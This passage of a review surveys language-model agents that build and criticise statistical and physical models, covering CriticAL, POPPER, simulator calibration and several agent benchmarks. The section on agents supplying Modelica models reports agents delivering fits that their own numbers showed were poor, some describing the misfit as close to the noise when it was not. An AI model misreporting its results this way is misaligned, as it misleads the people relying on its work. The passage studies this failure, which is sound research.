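Every model in this grammar is a Gaussian process, which assumes normally distributed noise. Comparing scores can identify the best of these models but cannot show that the noise is not normal. In 2015 James Lloyd and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed criticising such models by comparing held-out data with simulations. *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit* (2016) reused one of their examples and needed only 41 held-out points, and no simulations, to reject a fitted Gaussian process. But a general-purpose test like this returns a single number, from which an agent can learn that it should revise its model but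 not how.

Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, dropped the fixed grammar and had a version of GPT-4 write models as probabilistic programs, which describe how a random process generates data. Standard software fitted the programs. GPT-4 then acted as a critic. It received the best programs, their scores, and the mean and variance of their predictions, and wrote advice for the next round. The resulting models matched those of human experts in 9 of 12 cases (four datasets in three versions each).

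In one of the failures, knowledge of the subject led GPT-4 to the wrong model class. The data were counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura. Because they described an animal population, GPT-4 chose logistic growth, a standard model in ecology that could not reproduce the population's early decline. The rounds of criticism did not correct this. On simulated peregrine data, removing all labels led GPT-4 to use a flexible polynomial, and the score rose from −179 to −136, close to the expert model's −130.

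### How CriticAL works

The critic in that system always received the same summary statistics. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, let the language model choose them, in four steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4 Turbo) reads a description of the dataset, the names of its columns and the code of the fitted model. It does not see the data. It then writes test statistics as short Python functions, 24 of them in most of the experiments.
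2. The system runs a predictive check with each statistic, which gives a p-value.
3. It multiplies each p-value by the number of statistics, a method known as the Bonferroni correction, and discards every result that is still above the chosen threshold.
4. A language model describes each remaining discrepancy in words. A language model that revises programs receives this description, the Python function and the original program.

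Without the third step, 24 independent, calibrated checks at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about 71% of the time. With the correction, a statistic needs a raw p-value below about 0.002 to be flagged, so the system should simulate at least 500 datasets to measure a p-value that small.

Many of the statistics compare parts of the data. For radon measurements in houses, one function computed the difference in spread between basements and first floors. A model can match the overall spread of radon levels and still get the spread on both floors wrong.

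### Invented criticisms and missed faults

The filter is meant to stop invented criticisms. Li and colleagues tested it on simulated radon data in which the level depended on uranium and the floor of the house. The starting model left out the floor, and the dataset included irrelevant county and soil columns. CriticAL wrote 20 critiques and kept five, four of which correctly identified the floor as the problem. A language model that was only shown the data and predictions gave generic advice, and the reviser often responded by adding every available column. The fifth critique that CriticAL kept, that the model missed the range of radon levels, was true but vague, and it also led the reviser to add columns indiscriminately.

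In a second experiment, Li and colleagues paired simulated datasets with either the right model or a deliberately wrong one, such as a normal distribution for data with extreme values. CriticAL's false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At any given false-alarm rate, it found more of the real faults than checks on the mean and variance did. Those checks are easy to beat when the wrong model is a normal distribution, because fitting adjusts its parameters to match those two quantities.

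Li and colleagues also used CriticAL's critiques to revise models that people had written for real datasets. The revised model beat the original by more than two standard errors on 82% of datasets. This figure overstates the critic's performance because it uses the best of several revisions for each dataset. A comparison with a critic that saw only the model's code is more informative. CriticAL won by the same margin on 53% of datasets and lost on 29%. For this experiment, Li and colleagues raised the corrected significance threshold to 0.15 after looking at the p-values, because weaker discrepancies might still lead to better models.

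The filter can only evaluate the statistics it receives, so it does nothing about faults that the language model proposes no test for. In one dataset on mesquite bushes, the fitted model predicted negative values for a quantity that cannot be negative. CriticAL did not give good advice on this because it has access to neither the data nor the predictions. One benefit of withholding the data is that the critic cannot invent a statistic to match a chance pattern, as Kruschke did when he "rejected" a correct model for a supposed twist in its residuals.

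The p-value formula that Li and colleagues give also misses some faults. It counts only simulated values at or above the real one, so a real value far below the simulated ones gets a p-value near 1 and passes. For the coin that lands heads twice and then tails twice, the longest run is far too short, so a critic that proposed the longest run as its statistic would have chosen well but still missed the fault. A two-sided p-value avoids this problem.

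### Discovering theories of cognition

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, which uses a version of CriticAL with two-sided p-values. Auto-Psych proposes theories of human judgement, runs experiments on paid online participants, and revises the theories. In one of its three subject areas, people saw two sequences of coin tosses and picked the one that looked more random.

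In each round, a critic writes eight statistics for the best current theory. A theorist then sees the statistics that reveal a significant discrepancy and proposes new theories. Claude Opus 5.5 played both roles in two of the areas, and Gemini 3.8 Flash played both in the third.

Two of the original safeguards are weaker here. The instructions for the coin task tell the critic to read a sample of the responses before it writes its statistics. They also ask it to reason about the theory instead of searching for low p-values, but nothing enforces this. The theorist also receives every discrepancy with an uncorrected p-value of 0.05 or less, and the correction for multiple testing is used only to mark the stronger ones. With eight independent, calibrated checks, an adequate theory would get at least one false criticism in about a third of rounds. A false criticism does limited harm, because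 it only prompts the theorist to propose a new theory, which must still predict the data about as well as its best competitor to be kept.

The system found theories that predicted people's choices better than published ones in all three areas. For a language task, Prystawski and colleagues tested the winning theories from three separate runs in a preregistered experiment with 1,108 participants, and two significantly beat the best earlier model. The winning theory of coin tosses has 17 parameters for the group and six more for each person, whereas the published theories have at most seven in total. Removing its mechanisms one at a time showed that much of this complexity improved prediction. Prystawski and colleagues did not test the system without the critic, so these results do not show how much the critic contributed.

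### Programs that run but are wrong

*Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows why a language model that writes statistical programs can't check them adequately just by running them. A program that uses a Poisson distribution for counts assumes that their variance equals their mean. If the real counts vary more, that assumption is wrong, but the program still runs and returns numbers of the right shape, so it passes every software test.

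Xu and colleagues built 200 test cases from 14 kinds of statistical mistake. They then applied predictive checks, diagnostics of the fitting algorithm and scores on held-out data.

| Method | Wrong programs detected | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | 0% | 0% |
| Statistical checks, no comparison model | 62% | 2% |
| Same, plus a simple regression as a baseline | 68% | 2% |
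| Same, plus a search over standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Statistical checks with the correct program for comparison | 88% | 2% |

A research agent does not have the correct program, so the relevant range in practice is 62% to 78%. Xu and colleagues left out models that are hard to fit because the algorithm had difficulty fitting even the correct versions. The false-alarm rate would also be higher for these models.

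Simulation-based calibration detected only 5% of the mistakes on its own. This method simulates data from the program's assumptions and checks whether fitting recovers the parameter values that generated the data. It is a good test of the fitting software, but a program that is consistent with itself passes even if its assumptions are wrong for the real data.

These mistakes also occur when no one plants them. Nine language models each wrote 45 programs from neutral descriptions of a task. Among the programs that ran, the share with a statistical fault ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Xu and colleagues then asked the models to repair their own faulty programs with different kinds of feedback. The table pools 98 programs from the seven more capable models.

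| Feedback | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Results of the statistical checks | 84% |
| Code review by a language model | 71% |
| A general checklist for Bayesian modelling | 63% |
| Only that the program may be wrong | 46% |
| That all software tests passed | 36% |

Telling a model that its tests had passed was worse than telling it nothing. In a larger experiment with planted mistakes, this feedback lowered the repair rate from 36% to 27%, presumably because it made the models less willing to change a program. The 84% may be somewhat too high, since the repair loop's stopping rule uses the held-out score of the correct program.

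### Testing a hypothesis stated in words

Scientists often start with a claim that is not yet a statistical model, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signalling protein of the immune system. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests such claims. One language-model agent proposes a measurable consequence of the claim to test. A relevance checker discards tests that have too little to do with the claim, and a second agent writes code to run each remaining test on existing data, which gives a p-value.

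POPPER converts each p-value into a factor,

$$e=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1,$$

and multiplies the factors together. If there is no effect and the p-values are valid, each factor averages at most 1. As in Ma and colleagues' class test, the product then has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so POPPER can stop as soon as it does. In the ZAP70 example, the first results match $\kappa=0.5$:

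| Test | p-value | Factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Variants that change the gene's activity | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.8 |

The third test failed to produce a p-value, and the published final product implies that POPPER counted it as a factor of 0.5.

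POPPER tests the researcher's hypothesis indirectly, by trying to reject the null hypothesis that there is no effect and treating a rejection as support for the researcher's claim. To test a modelling framework with POPPER, an agent would have to make the framework the null hypothesis and derive consequences that must hold if the framework is right.

The error guarantee depends on that last condition. If a test's own null hypothesis can be false while the main one is true, rejecting it is not evidence for the claim. Huang and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling the data so that no real relationships remained. With a permitted error rate of 10%, POPPER running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly supported 8% of claims about interleukin-2 with its relevance checker and 34% without it. With the checker but the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, it wrongly supported 78%. The mathematics is the same in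 all three cases, but the guarantee holds only if the language model can tell which tests are relevant and carry them out correctly.

### Can a critic be independent of the proposer?

Most of these systems use one language model both to propose statistical models and to criticise them, so the criticism may be too lenient. This concern is weakest where the outcome depends on a calculation. CriticAL, for example, computes the p-value from data and simulations, so the language model's bias towards its own proposal cannot change it. The bias can still make the critic miss faults, but it does not create false alarms.

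POPPER's relevance checker is different because a language model makes the decision. Of 90 proposed tests, three of the researchers accepted 77% and the checker accepted 85%. The checker may be lenient towards proposals from its own model, or towards all proposals; the experiment doesn't show which. Even so, removing the checker quadrupled the error rate on the interleukin-2 claims, so a critic can be useful without being independent.

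The objection is strongest for the choice of what to test. Suppose a language model overlooks skewed data in 30% of the statistical models it writes and, as a critic, fails to test for skew 30% of the time. If the two failures are independent, 9% of the models keep the fault, but if they happen in the same cases, 30% keep it and the critic has not helped. The peregrine example looks like a shared failure, since GPT-4 had the same ecological knowledge in both roles and kept logistic growth in both. Prystawski and colleagues raise a related worry about science as a whole, that people may overlook good theories that a particular set of agents is unlikely to propose.

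There is also evidence that language models don't use everything they have learned when writing. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the models repaired 46% of their own faulty programs after being told only that something might be wrong. Auto-Psych also recovered four deliberately odd theories from simulated responses, including one in which sequences with more heads look more random. These theories would not have come from knowledge of psychology, although they were simpler than the published ones.

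None of these experiments compares a critic that uses the proposer's language model with one that uses a different language model on the same faults, so they do not measure how much the proposer's and critic's errors overlap. Detection rates for planted faults do not measure this either, because researchers chose the faults, and a language model may be good at finding mistakes it would never make. A fairer test would give both kinds of critic the same faulty programs written by language models.

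Until someone runs that test, an agent can reduce the risk by varying the information its critic receives. It could run one critic with the subject's labels and one without, since hiding the labels alone steered GPT-4 away from logistic growth. It could also run a fixed set of standard checks alongside those the language model proposes. The checks that found 62% of Xu and colleagues' planted mistakes included simple statistics that no language model had to propose, such as the standard deviation, the maximum and the number of zeros.

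## Good fits with wrong physics, and how agents handle them

CriticAL and similar systems test whether a model reproduces the data. But researchers often fit a simulator to measure something, such as the strength of gravity or how well a metal conducts heat. A simulator that lacks some of the physics can fit well, predict well and still give the wrong value, as the drag-free model does for the table-tennis ball over a short drop.

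Statisticians call such a quantity a physical parameter, because it has a true value outside the simulator. A tuning parameter has no such value, and a researcher can set it to whatever makes the simulator fit best. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave the standard way to describe an imperfect simulator:

$$z_i=\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i,$$

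where $z_i$ is a measurement, $x_i$ is the setting of the experiment, $\eta(x_i,\theta)$ is the simulator's output with parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The remaining term, $\delta(x_i)$, is the model discrepancy, the systematic difference between reality and the simulator run at its best parameter values. For physical parameters, the best values are the true ones. Ordinary fitting leaves this term out, so the parameters absorb as much of the missing physics as they can.

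### A machine with friction

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, uses a machine that turns effort $x$ into work to illustrate the problem. The simulator computes work as $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true value of $\beta$ is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$, a loss of 5% at an effort of 1 and 17% at an effort of 4.

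The table gives the estimates of $\beta$ from fitting the simulator to noisy data, with their standard deviations in brackets.

| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| No limit | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

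With efforts from 0.1 to 4, the true value is three standard deviations from the estimate after 11 measurements and more than six after 91, because the estimate hardly moves while its stated error shrinks. O'Hagan adds that even for this machine, seeing the curve in the measurements takes a lot of data.

An agent could still find evidence of missing physics by fitting $\beta$ separately to low and high efforts. If the simulator were right, the two estimates would agree, apart from noise. With 91 measurements, they differ by 0.083, nearly four times their combined error. Refitting to separate parts of the data like this takes little extra work.

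In O'Hagan's other example, an object heats up in a hot medium that is itself cooling. The simulator has one parameter for the heating rate and one for the cooling. When the data cover the longest period, the estimated cooling parameter is nearly right (0.401, against a true value of 0.413), but the estimated heating rate is 12.77 instead of 10, with a stated error of only 0.19. Independently confirming one parameter is therefore little evidence that the others are right.

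### Why data cannot separate discrepancy from parameters

Adding the discrepancy term to the fit does not by itself determine $\beta$, because for any value of $\beta$, some discrepancy makes the simulator match reality perfectly. At an effort of 4, the machine produces 2.17 units of work. If $\beta$ is 0.65, the simulator gives 2.6 and the discrepancy is −0.43. If $\beta$ is 0.50, the simulator gives 2.0 and the discrepancy is +0.17. The same subtraction works at every other effort, so unlimited data would reveal the machine's true curve but not $\beta$.

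The choice between these combinations therefore depends on the prior. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave the discrepancy a Gaussian process prior, a distribution over smooth curves, with an average of zero. For the machine, this gives a much wider range for $\beta$. The range no longer gets worse with more data, but it still misses 0.65. The prior treats gains and losses as equally likely, whereas friction only causes losses. Predictions become accurate within the range of the data, but the data don't constrain the discrepancy far outside that range.

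A better prior would make the discrepancy zero at zero effort and increasingly negative as effort increases. In *Learning about physical parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) found that modelling the machine's discrepancy recovers the true value only when the prior is realistic. The review *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) also calls careful priors essential.

*Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) splits the misfit into a part from missing physics and a part from wrong parameter values. This split is unique only if the researcher fixes the average size of the missing-physics part in advance, and a different choice gives a different parameter estimate. For a falling ball, Li and Xiong chose a positive average because they knew about air resistance. Other statisticians define the "true" parameter as the one that fits best, which is also unique. For the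 machine with efforts up to 4, this gives 0.565 rather than the machine's true value, so the definition suits tuning parameters but not physical ones.

An agent that can choose its experiments can instead measure where the discrepancy is small. With efforts up to 0.5, the machine's estimate would be only about 2% too low. The signal is weaker at low effort, so with the same number of measurements, the standard error would be eight times as large as with efforts up to 4. The agent does not need a formula for friction, but it needs some reason to think that the simulator is accurate at low effort.

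### The heated sample

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether AI agents handle this situation well. The benchmark, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is based on a common laboratory task in which a heater warms the front of a plate of unknown material while air cools the back. The agent has to find the conductivity $k$ (how easily heat flows through the material), the heat capacity (how much heat it stores) and the heat-loss coefficient (how fast it loses heat to the air).

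The agent receives data from one experiment and a simulator that it can run and fit within a computing budget. It can also design up to four experiments, choosing the heater's power, the duration and the thermometers' positions. At the end, it reports each property with a 95% range and states its conclusions. It also predicts the result of a measurement that it isn't allowed to make, with three times the permitted power and duration.

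The "real" plate is also a simulation, with a finer grid and sometimes extra physics, so Weston and colleagues know the true properties exactly. They do not tell the agent which of these situations it faces:

| Hidden situation | Good response |
|---|---|
| The data cannot determine all the properties | Report wide ranges, or run an experiment that separates the properties |
| The simulator's grid or time step is too coarse | Refine it before blaming the physics |
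| The simulator lacks some physics | Notice this and report ranges that allow for it |
| The simulator is too coarse and also lacks some physics | Fix the numerical error, then deal with the physics |
| The agent has several candidate simulators, of which one or none is right | Pick the right one, or recognise that none fits |
| Nothing is wrong (control task) | Trust the simulator |

The simulator leaves out one of four effects: conductivity that changes with temperature, a glued joint inside the plate, heat radiating from the front, or heat escaping through the sides. In one example with a glued joint, the simulator's best fit looks nearly perfect on a graph, but the fitted conductivity is 12% too low. The only clue is that the residuals follow a pattern and reach about 25 times the noise.

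About 30% of the tasks are controls. Without them, an agent could do well by distrusting every simulator and reporting wide ranges.

### How the score works

For a reported range from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $y$, all as base-10 logarithms, the interval score is

$$(u-l)+40\,\max(l-y,\,0)+40\,\max(y-u,\,0).$$

The first term is the width of the range. The other two are zero if the range contains the true value, and otherwise add a penalty of 40 times the size of the miss. A lower score is better. For a true conductivity of 0.70:

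| Reported range | Contains the truth? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 to 0.72 | Yes | 0.025 |
| 0.35 to 1.40 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 0.80 to 1.75 | No, misses by 14% | 2.66 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | No, misses by 64% | 8.66 |

Because of the factor of 40, an agent does best by giving the range it actually believes has a 95% chance of containing the truth. Raising the upper end slightly always increases the penalty for width by the amount raised, but it reduces the penalty for missing by 40 times that amount if the truth lies above the range. Raising it is therefore worthwhile only if the agent thinks there is more than a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance that the truth lies above the range. The same applies at the lower end, which leaves 95% in between.

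Weston and colleagues also report coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. Coverage is easier to understand than the interval score, but an agent can raise it by giving uselessly wide ranges, which the interval score penalises.

### Results at default settings

Weston and colleagues ran nine language models three times on each of 93 tasks, in October and November 2026. The simulator lacked physics in 38 of the tasks. The table shows the results at each model's default reasoning setting.

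| Model | Coverage, physics missing | Coverage, control tasks | Named the missing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 99% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 100% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 99% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 95% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 38% | 96% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 22% | 88% | 0% |
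| Muse Glimmer 30B (open-weight) | 20% | 90% | 0% |

The control results rule out general carelessness and general suspicion as explanations. Astra and the current Claude models (Fable 5.2 and the 5.5 series) also did very well when the data were weak or the simulator was too coarse. They covered the truth every time when one of several candidate simulators was right, but coverage fell to 30% for Opus and 15% for Sonnet 5.5 when none was. Only three tasks tested that last case. These models can follow a checklist of good practice, but most of them have trouble when no available simulator is right.

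In every episode with missing physics, the hidden measurement fell within the ranges that Astra and the current Claude models predicted, so a benchmark that graded only these predictions would have passed every one of these models. O'Hagan's results suggest that predictions so far outside the data should often fail. Wide ranges may partly explain why these did not, since the figure only counts how often the ranges contained the measurement.

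Fable and Astra reached high coverage without relying on wide ranges. Astra's median error was about 0.2%, against about 17% for Opus, and its ranges were about as wide as Opus's or narrower. When Opus missed the true value, its range was narrower than its error in 81% of cases. A hint to widen the ranges made no difference, so Opus needed better estimates rather than more caution.

### Naming the fault and measuring around it

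Two language models, Opus 5.5 and Astra, judged whether each agent's conclusions named the missing effect, without being told which agent had written them. The two models agreed in 98% of cases. Nobody checked their judgements against a person's, but the interval score doesn't depend on these judgements.

Opus's ranges contained the truth in 77% of cases when it named the effect and in about 54% when it didn't (calculated from its overall figure of 62%). Astra's ranges contained the truth in every case when it named the effect and in 82% when it didn't. Naming the effect was therefore associated with better answers, but it didn't guarantee that Opus's range was right.

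The difference was in the experiments and in the choice of data for the final fit:

| Behaviour when physics is missing | Fable 5.2 | Astra | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experiments run, out of 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Ran one at half the initial power or less | 50% | 70% | 8% | 42% |
| Based the answer on a single dataset | 94% | 96% | 39% | 56% |
| Misfit of the final fit, as a multiple of the noise | 1.5 | 1.4 | 21 | 16 |

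Gentle heating mattered in one of the development tasks, where the plate's conductivity rose with temperature but the simulator treated it as constant. Each fit therefore gave the conductivity at the temperature the plate had reached, while the task was to find the value at room temperature, 0.70. Opus heated the plate strongly in every experiment and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. In the table above, Opus scored 2.66 for this property and Astra scored 0.025.

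Opus had the data it needed, since a straight line through the results of its own two fits gives 0.71 at zero heating. But it reported a compromise between measurements that the simulator could not reproduce together, much as a fit to the machine's whole range of efforts gives a $\beta$ that is right for only one effort. Weston and colleagues acknowledge that an average over temperature would also be defensible for such a plate, although some of their tasks explicitly ask for the sample's actual physical properties.

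Astra adapted this approach to other effects. To limit heat loss through the sides, it ran experiments short enough to end before much heat could escape. For a glued joint, it placed thermometers inside the plate, found an unusually large temperature drop between a quarter and half of the way through, and calculated the conductivity from the material on either side.

Running an experiment at low heating power isn't enough. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 48 episodes, but in 37 of them it based its final answer on data that the simulator did not fit, and its coverage in those 37 was 49%. An agent also has to check that the simulator fits the low-power data to within the noise, and then leave the other data out of its estimate.

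Astra's 82% without a diagnosis comes mostly from one effect, heat loss through the sides. Astra named this effect in only one of 33 episodes, and the other 32 make up most of the roughly 39 episodes it failed to diagnose. Its ranges still contained the truth in 85% of side-loss cases, compared with 97% for Fable and 35% for Opus. This is good evidence that an agent can measure around a fault it has not identified, but weaker evidence about whether this would work for many kinds of fault.

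Instead of replacing its framework, a research agent can sometimes work under conditions where the framework is accurate. For example, an agent that knows its simulator fails under strong heating, but not why, can still measure a property under gentle heating. This works only if the agent can reach such conditions. Le Verrier, who used Newtonian gravity to study Mercury's orbit, could not move the planet farther from the Sun, where the theory is more accurate.

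The benchmark covers only heat conduction, and all four missing effects are well-known pitfalls of this measurement. They may have appeared in the models' training data, and an effect that nobody has described could be harder to name. Weston and colleagues collected no human results, so nobody knows whether a trained experimenter with the same tools would score above or below 62%. The budget of four experiments may also matter, since most models stopped before using all of it. The ranking applies to default settings, and Opus nearly matched Astra's default result when it reasoned at much greater length.

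### Delivering a fit that misses its own data

In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (October 2026), Frochte and Schmidt examined a simpler failure, in which agents hand over a model even though their own numbers show that it doesn't fit. They gave coding agents a description of a device, measurements of its behaviour, and the noise level. The agents had to build a model in Modelica, a programming language for physical systems, from a library of standard parts such as springs and resistors. Four of the devices were simulated: a mass on a damped spring, a sled with friction, an electric motor and a battery-powered drive train. The fifth was a real switching magnet.

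For the simulated devices, Frochte and Schmidt accepted a model if its root-mean-square misfit in every experiment was at most $\sqrt2$ times the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$. A model with systematic error $b$ has an average squared misfit of $\sigma^2+b^2$, so it can pass with a systematic error as large as the noise. The original instructions gave the noise level but not the threshold.

Nine of the sixteen language models in the study reached this standard at least once. These nine made 138 runs on the simulated devices and solved the task in 80 of them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all four tasks every time. In 39 of the 58 failures, the misfit of the agent's fitted model exceeded the threshold on the data the agent had used to fit it, with a median of 3.6 times the noise. Every language model behind these 39 runs had succeeded on another task.

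In 37 of the 39 runs, the agent's own figures already exceeded the threshold. In 23 runs, the agent mentioned the excess misfit or a limitation of the model in its report, often blaming the noise or the parts library, but delivered the model anyway. In ten others, it described the fit as close to the noise when it was not.

On the spring and sled tasks, the fault was often in an auxiliary assumption about the applied force. The data gave this force only at regular intervals, and many agents drew straight lines between the points. This made each sudden push gradual and slightly late, which no choice of mass or spring could correct. Of the 22 poor fits on these tasks, 17 used straight lines, compared with none of the 38 successful runs. On the spring task, eight runs from three language models all put the mass about 1.05% too low. They agreed because they made the same mistake in reconstructing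 the force, and replacing the model of the device would not have corrected the error.

Agents looked for patterns in the residuals more often in poor fits (19 of 22) than in successful runs (16 of 38), perhaps because an agent with a good fit has less reason to look.

Frochte and Schmidt then repeated three combinations of model and task that had often failed. Some runs used the original instructions, and others used a version that also stated the threshold. A third version told the agent to compare its misfit with the threshold, repair the model if necessary, and explain any misfit still above the threshold. The table shows how many runs solved the task.

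| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 5, spring | Claude Sonnet 5, sled | Qwen3.8, sled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Threshold stated | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Threshold, with instructions to compare, repair and report | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

In total, 13 of the 24 runs with a stated threshold succeeded, compared with none of the nine without one. In 23 of the 24, the agent compared its misfit with the threshold, and no report described an excessive misfit as close to the noise. But every successful agent also had to reconstruct the force without straight lines, which could not be inferred from the threshold. On the sled task, six of Sonnet 5's eight runs with a threshold still failed to meet it on their own fitting data, and the agent reported this in all six.

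Stating a threshold takes little effort and makes an agent's report more honest, even when the agent cannot find the fault. The increase in solved tasks is less certain because the groups are small and Frochte and Schmidt chose cases that had failed before.

### Wrong physics that no misfit reveals

A threshold on the misfit cannot catch every wrong model. On the drive-train task, Qwen3.8 delivered a model whose misfit was at most 1.03 times the noise and that also passed five experiments no agent had seen. But in one 20-second experiment, the model's motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and put out 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

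A motor of this kind has one constant that plays two roles. It sets both the voltage that the turning motor generates and the torque that each unit of current produces. Qwen3.8 built the motor from separate blocks and fitted the two roles independently, so the voltage constant $k_e$ came out at 0.614 and the torque constant $k_t$ at 1.158. The current $i$ follows

$$L\frac{di}{dt}=U-Ri-k_e\omega,$$

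where $U$ is the battery voltage, $R$ the resistance, $L$ the inductance and $\omega$ the motor's speed. Multiplying $U$, $R$, $L$ and $k_e$ by the same number leaves the current unchanged. The torque $k_t i$ is then unchanged too, and so is the speed. The task supplied only measurements of current and speed, so more data of the same kind could never expose the error.

Comparing the power entering and leaving the motor exposes the error with a single simulation. Frochte and Schmidt could simulate 68 models with a motor, and only this one failed the comparison. Most of the others used the library's motor part, in which both roles share one constant, so the error could not occur.

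## How agents respond to evidence against their own theory

The agents in the previous section received their simulator or parts library from someone else. An agent can also supply the wrong framework itself, either from its training or by guessing after its first few measurements. To recover, it has to give up its own expectation.

Belief revision means changing which hypothesis one accepts, or how confident one is in it, in response to evidence. Noticing an anomaly is not enough, because an agent may write that a result contradicts its theory and then keep the theory. An agent can also revise its beliefs without changing its final answer, as when it loses confidence in a theory but submits it anyway because the task requires an answer and it has no better one.

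### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in 22 simulated worlds whose laws of motion differ from those of our universe. In one, the force between two particles keeps switching between attraction and repulsion. In another, ten invisible particles pull on the ones the agent can see. The agent has up to 16 rounds to release test particles, receive slightly noisy measurements of their paths, and fit the parameters of any law it proposes. The agent is told that the laws may differ from ours.

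At the end, the agent submits a short explanation of the law and a program that predicts motion. To pass, the agent needs a mean squared prediction error below 10% of the variance of the paths and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the explanations against human-written rubrics.

In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36% respectively, and none of the other nine language models passed more than 9% within five attempts. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, about a fifth of Opus 4.7's, but its explanations scored about the same (0.59 against 0.61).

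Wiemann and colleagues also varied the number of rounds. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Opus 4.7 with two, four or eight rounds. After round four, its explanations and pass rate stopped improving significantly, while its prediction error kept falling. Opus 4.7 improved with every increase in the number of rounds and overtook GPT-5.5 at 16. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and refine its parameters instead of revising its picture of the world. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, for example, four GPT-5.5 fits in a row had about the same error, but the agent did not try a different kind of law.

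The plateau is weak evidence on its own, because a model that finds the right idea by round four has less room to improve afterwards. Wiemann and colleagues' analysis of failures makes the plateau even harder to interpret. On the eleven public worlds, the two models' predictions missed the error threshold in 50 runs, and the researchers had Opus 4.7 classify them. The last row of the table comes from a separate classification of the same runs.

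| What went wrong | Opus 4.7 (30 failed runs) | GPT-5.5 (20 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Misjudged when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |
| Met a contradiction and did not act on it | 8 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 most often failed because it never thought of the right kind of law, which fits the idea that it settles on a theory early. Opus 4.7 more often had evidence against its theory and did not act on it. In the world with invisible particles, one Opus 4.7 run measured accelerations 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could cause, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. No run in that world proposed unseen particles. Opus 4.7 usually tuned its existing theory instead, by increasing the pull of the visible particles. The counts behind these comparisons are small and rest on one language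 model's reading of the transcripts, some of which were its own, so they are better used as illustrations than as a ranking of the models.

Two Opus 4.7 runs in the world with the alternating force show how much the result can depend on the choice of experiments. In one run, the agent saw the velocities swing back and forth in its first data. It measured over longer times, found that the force depended on time, and submitted the right law after four rounds. In the other run, the agent inferred a constant force from the particles' early motion and then measured over shorter and shorter times, in which the force barely changes. These later experiments could not produce evidence against its theory, so the agent was not ignoring any when it submitted the wrong law after five rounds.

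### Real laws and altered versions

A wrong theory in these worlds could come from training or from the agent's early data. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of training by pairing each of 44 real laws with an altered version. Twenty are classic laws, with alterations such as making a pendulum's period depend on the mass of its bob, or making the force between electric charges inversely proportional to distance instead of to its square. The other 24 come from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs.

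The agent has to find a formula from no data, from four preset observations, or from experiments it chooses itself. The simulators add no noise. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results. The first figure in each cell is the share of episodes in which all its predictions fell within tolerance, and the second is the share in which it also found the exact formula.

| Law | No data | Four preset observations | Own experiments |
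|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, real | 57% / 37% | 100% / 67% | 100% / 63% |
| Classic, altered | 0% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 95% / 1.7% |
| New, real | 24% / 0% | 90% / 21% | 100% / 19% |
| New, altered | 0% / 0% | 42% / 10% | 99% / 17% |

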